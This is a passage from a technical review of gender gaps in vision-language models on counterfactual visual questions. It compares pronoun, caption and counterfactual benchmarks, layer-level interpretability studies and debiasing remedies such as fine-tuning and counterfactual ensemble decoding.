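A model that is more accurate on women can still have a positive drop gap, because it has more accuracy to lose on them. Phi-3.5-vision's average scores were about 43.6% on men and 50.0% on women. If suppositions cut both scores in half, the drop gap would be 3.2 points, even though the model would still be more accurate on women. Xiang and colleagues didn't test suppositions, so the model's real drop gap is unknown. But an error gap against men on plain questions doesn't contradict the C-VQA finding. If anything, it makes it more plausible that higher starting accuracy on women explains that finding.

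### Pronouns and captions

Xiang and colleagues also tested six models on tasks that require identifying the person's gender. In the pronoun task, the model receives a photograph and the start of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "his" and "her" as the next word. Some photographs show only the doctor, and the word after the pronoun is an object, such as "stethoscope". Others show two people, and the word after the pronoun is "patient".

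In the caption task, the model describes a photograph in one sentence. The caption counts as an error if it names the wrong gender or both genders. The photographs come from COCO and a smaller collection called DCI (Densely Captioned Images). The COCO photographs have the same gender labels as those in the C-VQA comparison.

The table shows the error gap for each model in percentage points. As before, a positive number means more errors on men.

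| Model | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people | Captions, COCO | Captions, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −8.89 | −0.94 | 0.84 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −45.36 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Idefics3 | −1.45 | −8.10 | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.04 | 35.91 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.35 | −3.36 | 0.00 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.90 | 3.64 | 0.19 | −0.84 |

On the same photographs, MiniCPM made far more pronoun errors on women, while Phi-3.5-vision made far more on men. The two-person test has about 130 photographs of each gender, so the margin of error is at most about 12 points. Both models' gaps exceed that, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. The other four models' gaps are within the margin.

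A large pronoun gap can come from a preference for one word. A model that always chose "his" would be right for every man and wrong for every woman, even if it could tell them apart. That preference wouldn't affect its answers to most visual questions, such as whether someone is sitting or standing. This may be why MiniCPM's gap was 45 points on pronouns but only about one point on questions.

The caption gaps are much smaller, and some come from very few photographs. DCI has only 119 test photographs of each gender, so a gap of 0.84 points is a difference of one photograph. Xiang and colleagues point out that Qwen-VL, MiniCPM and Qwen3-VL favour different genders on COCO and DCI, but one more or one fewer mistake on DCI would remove each reversal.

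Idefics3 shows a small but better-supported gap against women on COCO, with caption errors for 19 of 1,065 women and one of 1,065 men. This is the clearest result in the table from photographs like those in C-VQA.

The scoring also favours models that avoid mentioning gender, because a caption such as "a person on a bench" counts as correct. Phi-3.5-vision mentioned gender in only 21% of its COCO captions, compared with 91% for MiniCPM. Phi-3.5-vision's gap of −0.09 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do if it had to state a gender.

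Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model's gender bias from a single dataset or task. Phi-3.5-vision, for example, favours women on pronoun and question tasks but has almost no gender gap on captions. The same caution applies to the C-VQA gender result.

### How pronoun accuracy differed in 2023

The pronoun photographs come from *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a set of 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. In 230 of the photographs there is one person, and in the other 460 there are two. The researchers tested six CLIP-type models, which choose which caption better fits a picture, and two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT.

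The gap here is accuracy on men minus accuracy on women, so a positive value favours men, whereas a positive error gap favours women. Five of the eight models did better on women when the photograph showed one person, and a different set of five did so when it showed two.

BLIP-2, which was also one of the models in C-VQA, was 9 points more accurate on women in photographs of one person but 7 points more accurate on men in photographs of two. The 95% margins of error are roughly 7 and 8 points, so only the first gap exceeds its margin, and only slightly. These results therefore give no sign that BLIP-2 generally had more trouble recognising women.

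GIT had the most lopsided result. When a photograph showed a man and a woman, its accuracy was 48%, close to guessing, but it was 47 percentage points more accurate when the person in the named occupation was a woman. These figures imply that it chose "her" about three-quarters of the time whether that person was a man or a woman, so its answers seem not to have depended on which person the sentence was about.

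The direction of the bias also depended on the task. VisoGender includes a search task in which CLIP-type models rank photographs by how well they fit a neutral phrase such as "the doctor and their patient". CLIP matched pronouns more accurately for women, but it ranked photographs of men higher in these searches.

Newer models do somewhat better on pronouns. On the photographs of two people, BLIP-2 got 24% of the pronouns wrong in 2023, while Qwen3-VL got 16% wrong in the 2026 test. The comparison is approximate because Xiang and colleagues set some photographs aside as examples and could no longer download others. Qwen3-VL's gender gap is also smaller than BLIP-2's and favours women instead of men, but both gaps could be due to chance.

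### How an average can hide opposite gaps

BLIP-2's pronoun accuracy tended to be higher for men in occupations with few women, such as engineering, and higher for women in occupations with few men. Averaging over all 23 occupations cancels out much of this difference.

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, found the same problem in object recognition. They tested CLIP and two systems built on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. None of the three was trained on the test's object categories. The test used 25,215 photographs and covered 408 categories of objects and other concepts, each appearing with at least 50 men and 50 women.

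For each concept, the researchers compared average precision, which measures how reliably a model identifies the concept without false alarms. All three models did better on some concepts when the photograph showed a man and on others when it showed a woman. They identified neckties better in photographs of men, for example. Averaged over all concepts, the difference between men and women was small, even though individual concepts had large gaps.

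Some of these gaps also appeared in a second dataset, COCO. CLIP had gaps of more than 5 points in the same direction in both COCO and the main dataset, Visual Genome, for 20 of the objects they share, and Detic did for 15. These gaps are therefore unlikely to be due only to the choice of photographs in one dataset.

Some gaps may arise because the task was harder for photographs of one gender, rather than because of how a model treats gender. Hall and colleagues found that what annotators counted as a "necktie" could differ between photographs of men and women, and that hair could be more prominent for one group.

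The C-VQA drop gap is also an average over questions about laptops, zebras, goggles and many other subjects. Suppose a model lost 10 points more on women when the question was about clothes and 10 points more on men when it was about sport. Its drop gap would be zero if there were equal numbers of both kinds of question, but 3.3 points if there were twice as many about clothes, and the model would then appear to lose more points on women in general. Breaking the results down by subject would reveal the difference, but 207 photographs of women are too few to divide among many subjects.

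### Counterfactual questions about video

Newer models do better on some counterfactual questions than the models tested in C-VQA, though the improvement is uneven. *DMC-CF*, by another team (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is the most comparable recent benchmark. It puts the supposition in the question, as C-VQA does, but uses short videos of real events instead of photographs.

Annotators described the causes and effects in 1,614 clips and wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions, which the team converted to yes/no format. In one example, a block slides along a rough wooden board and stops, and the supposition is that the board was perfectly smooth. The right answer to each of these questions is "yes" because the outcome it describes would follow from the supposition.

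The team made questions with the answer "no" by replacing the supposition with something already true in the clip. For example, supposing that the board was rough wouldn't change the outcome, because the board was already rough and the block would still stop. A model that ignored suppositions and answered from the clip would therefore do well on the "no" questions and badly on the "yes" questions.

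The team then used an AI model to write harder questions with two suppositions each. These make up about a third of the full set of roughly 15,000 questions. The second supposition prevents the outcome in about half of them and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

| Model | One supposition, answer "yes" | One supposition, answer "no" | Two suppositions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 90.5% | 55.2% | 68.9% |
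| Claude 4 | 72.6% | 85.0% | 58.1% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 63.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 42.8% | 92.4% | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 80.2% | 54.9% | 73.7% |

Qwen3-VL Instruct shows the old failure most clearly. It answered "no" to about three-quarters of the questions with one supposition, although "yes" was correct for half of them. The DMC-CF paper suggests that the model may answer "no" whenever the supposition conflicts with the video, without working out what would follow from the supposition.

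The "Thinking" version of the same model, which reasons before answering, was right on 84.4% of the "yes" questions, nearly twice as many. Training a model to reason may work better than prompting it to, since asking for step-by-step reasoning did little or nothing for the four end-to-end models that Zhang and colleagues tried it on in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also almost equally accurate on both kinds of question. For one supposition, at least, these two models rarely answer from what the video shows instead.

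Questions with two suppositions are much harder. All five models scored between 48% and 63% on them, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the errors could be in the answer key, since an AI model worked out which second supposition would change the outcome. The team had people check whether 50 of these questions depended on the video and whether they contained irrelevant inventions, but those people did not check whether the official answers were right.

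DMC-CF doesn't report results by gender. Its categories include social events and people's intentions, so many of the clips should show people, and a researcher could use them to compare results for men and women. The questions about each gender would need the same proportion of "yes" and "no" answers. GPT-5.2 is about 31 points more accurate when the correct answer is "no", so a difference of 10 percentage points in that proportion would create an accuracy gap of about 3 points even if gender had no effect.

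### Counterfactual pictures

Other recent benchmarks use altered pictures and ask a plain question about each one. In VLMBias, a 2025 test by Vo and colleagues, models averaged 17.05% accuracy on altered pictures such as the three-legged chicken. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test called PriVE-Bench, with 1,469 altered pictures that cover missing parts, unusual counts, changed logos, everyday objects and brain scans.

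GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The six open models scored between 27.5% and 40.3% on the altered pictures. Most wrong answers matched how the thing shown usually looks. On the altered pictures, for example, GPT-5 gave this kind of answer 51.3% of the time and another wrong or unclear answer only 2.0%.

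These scores don't show how far models have improved since VLMBias. The pictures differ, and some of PriVE-Bench's questions offer a choice of answers, which makes guessing easier. But Sun and colleagues also reminded the models of the usual answer before asking each question. Ordinary users wouldn't normally do that, and it probably lowered accuracy.

Showing the altered part of the image more clearly helped only some models. A magnified view raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, but neither a cropped nor a magnified view raised average accuracy for five of the six open models. These five still gave wrong answers when the altered part was large and easy to find, so difficulty detecting it can't be the only cause of their errors.

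*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 300 pairs of generated pictures. In each pair, one picture is ordinary and the other contradicts common sense with an unusual number (such as a hand with six fingers), relationship (such as mice hunting cats) or property (such as blue bananas). Even strong models often chose the commonsense answer over what the picture showed.

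The four newer benchmarks compare with C-VQA as follows:

| Benchmark | Where the change is | What it shows | Results by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias (2025) | Picture | Mostly animals, logos and other familiar things | No |
| PriVE-Bench (2026) | Picture | Objects, logos and brain scans | Not in the main results |
| CDH-Bench (2026) | Picture | People, animals and objects | No |
| DMC-CF (2026) | Question | Short videos of real events | No |

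None of them can show whether the drop gap has grown, shrunk or changed direction. Fewer errors on counterfactual questions wouldn't show this either, because a model could improve more for one gender than the other. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the accuracy figures may be out of date.

### Measuring the drop as a share

CDH-Bench does offer a measure that would be useful for the gender comparison. Its creators divide the fall in accuracy by the accuracy on ordinary pictures:

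- relative drop = (ordinary accuracy − counterfactual accuracy) ÷ ordinary accuracy

Which model looks worse can depend on whether the drop in accuracy is measured in points or as a share of the original accuracy. In PriVE-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 83.7% to 40.3%, a drop of 43.4 points, while Gemma-3-27B fell from 68.2% to 30.5%, a drop of 37.7 points. Qwen3-VL lost more points, but Gemma lost a larger share, 55% compared with 52%.

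The same calculation for men and women would help show whether a drop gap comes only from a difference in starting accuracy. In the Phi-3.5-vision example, the relative drop is 50% for both genders, even though the drop gap is 3.2 points. If the C-VQA models had a larger relative drop for women, a difference in accuracy on the plain questions couldn't explain the finding.

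## Whether the cause lies in the training data, the vision component or the language model

Training on fewer pictures of women could make a model less accurate on every question about them, but that alone would not produce the reported drop gap. If adding a supposition to the question reduces accuracy by the same proportion for both groups, lower starting accuracy on women makes the drop gap negative, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a positive gap for most end-to-end models.

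A cause can explain a positive gap only if it means that adding the counterfactual supposition worsens the model's answers more for pictures of women than for pictures of men. Asking where the cause lies also assumes that the gap is real, which the published figures can't establish.

### Fewer questions about women, and different answers

In 2022, Hirota and colleagues counted the questions about men and women in five VQA datasets. They classified the questions by their wording and left out those that mentioned both genders or neither. VQAv2's training and validation sets had 64,990 questions about men and 31,690 about women. The ratio was about two to one in three of the other datasets and 1.7 to one in the fourth.

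The imbalance probably starts with the photographs, many of which come from COCO. Zhao and colleagues collected gender labels for people in COCO images and found twice as many men as women. They started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept people whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, which left 15,762 images. To check the labels, they mixed five images with agreed answers into each batch of 50, and crowd workers could submit a batch only if they labeled those five correctly.

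The C-VQA comparison also has few photographs of women, which makes its result less precise. A shortage of such photographs can make a model worse at answering only if it is in the training data.

The answers differ as well. "Skateboarding" was the answer to 835 VQAv2 questions about men and 60 about women. Hirota and colleagues adjust for the larger number of questions about men with this score:

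- bias score = count for men ÷ (count for men + r × count for women)

Here r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score of 0.5 means the answer is equally common for both. "Skateboarding" scores about 0.87, so it is nearly seven times as common per question about men as per question about women. "Pink", "purple", "blonde" and "umbrella" were notably more common for women.

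None of these words can be an answer in C-VQA-Real, where every answer is a number, "yes" or "no". They could still shape a model's expectations, but this might make the drop in accuracy smaller for women, not larger. A model trained on few examples of women skateboarding might wrongly answer "no" to "Is she skateboarding?" If the question then supposed that she had put the board away, "no" would be right. The same expectation would therefore lower accuracy on the original question and raise it on the counterfactual one.

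Stereotyped answers in the data could affect suppositions more directly. Hirota and colleagues read over 300 examples from each dataset and found that VQAv2 workers often relied on stereotypes when the picture didn't show the answer. Asked what two women were talking about, for example, some workers answered "men", "hair" or "shopping". The picture doesn't show the outcome of a supposition either, so a model trained on such answers might rely on stereotypes there too. But workers also gave stereotyped answers about men, so this doesn't predict which gender would have the larger drop.

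### What the vision component could contribute

LLaVA's image encoder receives only the picture, so if it fails to recognise something in a picture of a woman, it does so whether or not the question contains a supposition.

There is some evidence that pictures contribute more to gender bias than words do. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied GLIP, a model that looks for objects in a picture from a list of names. They measured how much its false alarms differed between photographs of men and women:

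- bias = sum over objects of |false-alarm rate for men − false-alarm rate for women|

Across 66 kinds of object in COCO, the differences between photographs of men and photographs of women totalled 1.434, or about 2 percentage points per kind of object. Randomly splitting the photographs of one gender into two halves gave a total of 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, so most of the difference between genders isn't noise.

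Masking the people in the photographs cut the total by 32.57%. Replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person" cut it by 15.48%. On a second dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 12.98% and 5.64%.

The comparison favours images, though, because masking a person removes their clothes and pose as well as their apparent gender, while the text was little more than a list of objects, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. GLIP also has no large language model and doesn't answer questions, so the result may not apply to LLaVA or InstructBLIP.

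A weakness in the vision component could still produce a drop gap indirectly. A model can be right by a wide margin, with the correct answer far more probable than any other, or by a narrow one. Suppose that adding a supposition turns every narrowly right answer into a wrong one and changes nothing else. An invented model tested on 100 photographs of each gender might then do this:

| | Right by a wide margin | Right by a narrow margin | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Accuracy drop |
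|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 20 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Women | 25 | 35 | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

The drop in accuracy differs by 15 points between men and women, even though the model was equally accurate for both on the original questions. Too few women in the training data could cause the narrower margins, and so could also affect the drop. Nobody appears to have compared these margins for men and women on C-VQA.

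### Why Xiao and colleagues point to the language model

The GenderBias-VL preprint reports three correlations that bear on where bias comes from. For the first, Xiao and colleagues compared each model's average bias for every occupation with that occupation's gender balance in US labour statistics. The correlation averaged 0.68 across 14 models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. A rank-based measure of the same relationship averaged 0.56, which means that, ignoring ties, about 78% of pairs of occupations were in the same order by bias as by gender balance.

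Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias comes from the training data. That is plausible, but both text and pictures reflect who does which job, so the correlation can't show whether the bias comes from the language model or the vision component. The test also compares each male-dominated occupation only with female-dominated ones, so a model that only sorted jobs into "men's" and "women's" could produce a sizeable correlation without tracking the actual percentages.

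The second correlation is between bias when only the picture changes gender and bias when only the question does. It averaged 0.77, so occupations that a model associated with men in pictures were usually the ones it associated with men in text. Xiao and colleagues argue that the language model does the reasoning in both cases, so a stereotype in the language model should have a similar effect whether gender comes from the picture or the words. But the image encoder could have learned the same stereotypes separately, from captioned pictures on the web.

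Xiao and colleagues gave the occupation test to two CLIP-type image encoders on their own, then compared each encoder's bias with that of full models built on it. This third correlation averaged only 0.26, which suggests that the full models don't simply inherit the encoder's biases.

| Full model | Accuracy | Correlation with its encoder's bias |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 0.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 56.1% | 0.19 |
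| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9% | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 64.0% | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 68.8% | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6% | 0.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1% | 0.52 |

The more accurate models match their encoders much more closely, which the average does not show. Across these seven models, accuracy and the correlation with the encoder are correlated at about 0.95. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly chose an option by its position, so its answers could hardly reflect the encoder's biases or the content of the picture. The two models that did best on the test had correlations of 0.44 and 0.52, so the encoder could have a fair amount of influence on their answers.

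All three correlations concern plain questions about jobs, so none shows that adding a supposition reduces accuracy more for images of women than for images of men. The best reason to suspect the language model is that it has to work out what the supposition changes. InstructBLIP's drop in accuracy on C-VQA was also much smaller with Flan-T5-XXL than with Vicuna-7B, although both versions use the same image encoder. It is unknown whether the choice of language model also affects the difference between men and women without Zhang and colleagues' values for each gender.

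### Replacing activity inside the network

Researchers can also look for gender effects by changing a model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, did this with several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. (They are a different team from the one that labelled COCO, though they used its labels.) The method has five steps:

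1. Ask the model about a person using the labelled gender, such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", and record the activity at one layer.
2. Ask again with the gender reversed, and record the activity at the same layer.
3. Run the reversed question once more, but replace that layer's activity with a blend of the two recordings, 40% from the first and 60% from the second.
4. Measure how much the replacement changes the model's tendency to answer "yes".
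5. Repeat this for other layers.

The team divides the effect of the replacement by the total effect of reversing the gender word:

- contribution = effect of replacing one layer's activity ÷ total effect of reversing the gender word

These are the contributions on COCO photographs:

| Model | First language layer | Middle language layer | Late language layer | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
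| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 27% | 28% | 23–24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67% | 84% | 87% | 63–64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49% | 59% | 60% | About 48% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 7% | 26% | 27% | About 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 3% | 12% | 18% | About 0% |

In all five models, the largest effects were in the language layers. But replacing the activity at a late layer also carries over whatever the earlier layers computed, so the bias could have started in an earlier layer.

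The results for the vision layers are harder to explain. The experiment changes a word in the question, not the picture, and LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question. Its activity should be identical in both runs, so replacing it should change nothing. Replacing the vision layers' activity had no effect in InstructBLIP, but the team reports sizeable effects for all three LLaVA models. InstructBLIP's pattern also reversed when the question didn't mention an occupation, and the vision layers then had the larger effect.

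The total effect includes some correct behaviour as well as bias. If the photograph shows a female nurse, "yes" is right for "a female nurse" and wrong for "a male nurse", so a model that recognises the person's gender should change its answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the most sensitive layers were the best places to intervene. They weakened some of the connections in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much less often the model said "yes" to the wrong gender. They report a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's sensitivity and the improvement. Recalculating it from their six published pairs of values gives about −0.18 if sensitivity means the size of the effect. With so few layers, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The middle language layer was the second most sensitive, yet weakening connections there barely changed the answers.

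Weakening the vision layers seemed to work well, but the team warns that a model with damaged vision may just say "no" more often, which would look like less bias on this test. The same damage could also shrink the drop gap in C-VQA by lowering accuracy on the original questions.

### A female signal that fades before the answer

Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the picture instead of the question. They generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible, such as people without faces, and a person checked each picture. The main test covered four models and 15 occupations, with 60 pictures of each occupation.

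When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When forced to guess "male" or "female", all four often chose "male", even for jobs done mostly by women:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
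| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

To score the gender signal inside the models, the researchers found the 20 male or female words closest to the activity for each patch of the picture:

- gender score = (number of female words − number of male words) ÷ 20

They then averaged the scores of the 5% of patches with the strongest signal, and repeated this at each layer.

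For jobs such as florist, hairdresser and preschool teacher, the signal leaned female in the middle of the network, then fell sharply by the last layer. For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted through the last layer. The researchers never found the reverse, a model that leaned male internally but answered "female".

Two further experiments suggest that the middle-layer signal affects the answer. Removing a "female minus male" direction from Qwen2-VL's image activations at layer 16 cut "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers across three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. These tests used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

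The female signal also faded in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, though less sharply, so instruction tuning probably didn't create the pattern. When the model received the name of a job without a picture, the female signal grew in the late layers instead. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations come from the vision encoder. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the signal from the picture fades inside the language model's layers. The cause could be how the language model handles information from pictures.

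This result doesn't directly explain the drop gap. The C-VQA comparison includes only photographs that annotators could label as male or female, and models usually report gender correctly when it is clear. Most C-VQA questions don't ask about gender either, and a model could lose information about the gender of the people in the water and still count them correctly. The result does show that information can be present in the middle of a network and fail to reach the answer, but the study didn't test whether suppositions make this worse.

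### Untested explanations and how to test them

No published study appears to have tested any of the following explanations for a drop gap.

One is that models fall back on habitual answers when a question gets harder, and that these answers are wrong more often for pictures of women. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, provide some support for the first half. They asked five models to fill in a missing word in a sentence about a picture. In one picture, women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball, but the words "Some women are playing" and "on the beach" make "volleyball" a tempting answer. The researchers measured the strength of that temptation from the text alone:

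- strength of habit = P(the model's guess without the picture) ÷ [P(that guess) + P(the right word)]

Across 2,839 items, all five models were less likely to answer correctly when the habit was stronger. Even when a model had correctly answered simpler questions about what the picture showed, its accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower for the strongest habits. Some of those comparisons used few items, and Fang and colleagues didn't compare men and women.

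To test this on C-VQA, researchers could ask each counterfactual question with a blank picture and record the model's habitual answer. They could then sort the wrong answers given with the real picture into three kinds, which are the habitual answer, the answer to the original question, and the number in the supposition. Some answers will fit more than one kind and would need a separate count, such as when the habitual answer is also the answer to the original question. If habit explains the gap, habitual answers should account for most of the extra losses on women.

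Narrow margins on the original questions could also explain the gap between the drops for men and women. To test this, researchers would record how much more probable the right answer was than its closest rival on each original question, then compare questions about men and women that have similar margins and are of similar types. If narrow margins are the cause, the gap should shrink or disappear. To find out whether a shortage of women in the training data causes the narrow margins, researchers could train copies of one model on equally large datasets that differ only in the share of women.

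The training data might also contain fewer hypothetical questions about women than about men, which would give models less practice at combining a supposition with a picture of a woman. VQAv2 has few hypothetical questions about anyone, but other instruction data may have more. Researchers could count the hypothetical questions about each gender, then train two copies of a model on the same hypothetical questions, one with mostly men in the pictures and the other with mostly women. If this explanation is right, the difference between women and men in how much accuracy drops on hypothetical questions should be smaller, or even reversed, in the copy trained mostly on pictures of women.

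The person's gender may also interfere with how the language model handles the supposition. To test this without a picture, the model could read "Two women are in the water" or "Two men are in the water", then say how many people there would be if 3 more came. A drop gap in this test would point to the language model, since no image is involved.

If the gap appeared only with pictures, the next step would be to ask the same two questions about both versions in gender-swapped image pairs. Chen and colleagues' face-only edits would suit this, though they might not work for the smallest people in COCO, whose faces may be only a few pixels wide.

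Activation replacement could then help to find where the difference arises. Researchers would run the model on a picture of a woman and replace its activations, one layer at a time, with those from the matching picture of a man. They would do this for both the original and the counterfactual question. A layer may contribute to the larger drop in accuracy between the two questions for women if replacing its activations improves the counterfactual answer more than the original one. Equal improvement on both might explain lower accuracy on women, but not the larger drop.

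The fading female signal could also affect answers to questions that use "she" or "her". If the model's representation of the person as a woman weakens, it might have trouble matching these words to her, especially in a longer question with a supposition. Researchers could test this by replacing the gendered words with "the person" in both versions of each question and checking whether the gap shrinks. This explanation couldn't account for losses on questions without gendered words, such as the one about the people in the water.

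## Whether known remedies would close the gap

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce gender bias in VLMs, but none of the studies reviewed here tested a remedy on original and counterfactual questions split by gender. Most instead measured outcomes such as whether a model links men with leadership. Whether a remedy would shrink the drop gap depends on how it works and what causes the gap.

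### Fine-tuning and lighter alternatives

Girrbach and colleagues tried five remedies on five of the 22 models they studied. They asked each model about the traits, skills and suitable jobs of people in photographs, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options. Their bias score is the share of traits, skills or jobs for which the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women.

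Four of the remedies use the same measure of error, or loss:

- loss = |P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

The loss is zero when the model assigns "yes" and "no" equal probability. That suits these questions, because a photograph can't show whether someone is moody or works well under pressure.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers of the language model to reduce this loss. LoRA fine-tuning keeps those layers fixed and trains small add-on matrices. Prompt tuning trains 20 artificial tokens placed before every prompt. Pruning deletes the parts of the language model that contribute most to the loss and least to general performance. The fifth remedy needs no training and adds an instruction, such as a reminder not to judge people by their gender.

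The table gives averages over the five models. MMBench and MME are general tests of VLMs.

| Remedy | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased jobs | Change in MMBench score | Change in MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – |
| Added instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −10.9% | −2.5% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59.2% | −57.0% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35.4% | −16.9% |
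| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24.0% | −17.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −9.6% | −13.6% |

Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, or LoRA to keep more of the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning worked best on InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, where it halved the bias score for traits and nearly eliminated it for skills and jobs. But both kinds of fine-tuning raised the bias score of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the only one of the five also in the C-VQA comparison. It started out the least biased, and the score counts significant differences of any size, so the increase may reflect small differences.

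The loss is a bigger problem for C-VQA, where the questions have right answers. If the model learned to treat "yes" and "no" as equally likely there too, it would be right about half the time on every yes/no question. The accuracy drop on those questions would be close to zero for both men and women, and so would the drop gap, but the answers would be useless. The fall in MME scores suggests this could happen, since MME consists of yes/no questions. Girrbach and colleagues also noticed that training evened out the probabilities of all three options, even though "unsure" isn't part of the loss.

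### Averaging male and female versions of a picture

A newer method changes how the model chooses each word and leaves its parameters alone. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, have the model process each picture as if the person were a man and as if the person were a woman, then combine the results. "Counterfactual" refers here to the swapped gender, not to a supposition in the question. The method works like this:

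1. The researchers run photographs of men and women through the model in advance. At each vision layer, they train a simple classifier to separate the two groups, which gives a male–female direction in the model's internal activity.
2. When a new picture arrives, the method shifts its activity along this direction, away from the person's apparent gender. It doesn't create an actual picture.
3. The language model processes both the original and the shifted version.
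4. At several middle and late layers, the method converts each version's activity into probabilities for the next word. It selects the layer where the two sets of probabilities differ most.
5. It takes a weighted average of the two versions' scores at that layer, and excludes any word to which the original version gave less than a tenth of the top word's probability.
6. The model chooses its next word from the result, skips the remaining layers, and repeats the process for the following word.

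The weights are meant to favour whichever version is less uncertain about a word. For a word with probability p in the original version and q in the shifted one, the original version's weight is:

- weight = e^(−u) ÷ [e^(−u) + e^(−v)], where u = −p log p and v = −q log q

With natural logarithms, u and v can't exceed 0.37, so each weight stays between 0.41 and 0.59. The method is therefore close to a plain average. This helps explain why making the weights four times more or less sensitive to uncertainty barely changed the bias.

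Xiao and colleagues tested the method on the ten highly biased pairs of occupations from GenderBias-VL, an earlier benchmark by the same lead researcher. They used a tenth of the questions to choose how far to shift the pictures, and the rest to measure the results:

| Model | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 7.9 | 68.5% | 68.9% |
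| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 4.1 | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 76.1% | 78.8% |

These are large reductions, and average accuracy on MMBench fell by less than a point. However, generating text takes about 42% longer with the method. It also needs full access to the model, so people who use a commercial model through its website or API can't apply it.

Both the averaging and the choice of layer seem to have mattered. Removing the gender direction from the model's activations for the image, without averaging two versions, reduced bias by less than a point in all three models. Averaging at the last layer instead of the layer with the greatest disagreement left LLaVA-1.5 with a bias of 11.1 points. Earlier work, however, found only a weak link between a layer's sensitivity to gender and the benefit of intervening there.

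Of the remedies tested so far, averaging best fits the theory that a person's gender interferes with how the model handles a supposition. But averaging can close a gap by making the answers about men worse. Take the question about two people in the water, with 3 more joining them. Suppose a model scores the right answer, 5, one unit above the wrong answer, 3, if the two people look like men, and two units below it if they look like women. A plain average puts 3 ahead by half a unit in both cases, so the model now gets the question wrong for men as well as women.

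The method also helps less if the gap comes from the surroundings, because the shift is meant to leave them unchanged. The researchers learned the male–female direction from photographs that focus on one person, so it may not work as well on COCO photographs of people who are small or crowded together.

### Separating the subject from the background

In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead targeted bias from an image's background. They worked with CLIP, which labels an image by scoring how well it matches a description of each category. A background can raise the score of a category that often appears with it, even if nothing from that category is in the image.

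Their method needs no retraining. It divides the picture into patches and estimates how likely each one is to be background:

- background weight = 1 − the patch's best match with any category, on a scale from 0 to 1

Weighted averages of the patches give one summary of the subject and another of the background. The method subtracts the background's score from the whole picture's score, so that a category gets less credit for matching the scenery. It then mixes the subject with many other scenes, corrects the scores of these imaginary pictures in the same way, and combines everything:

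- final score = (1 − λ) × corrected score of the real picture + λ × average corrected score of the imaginary ones

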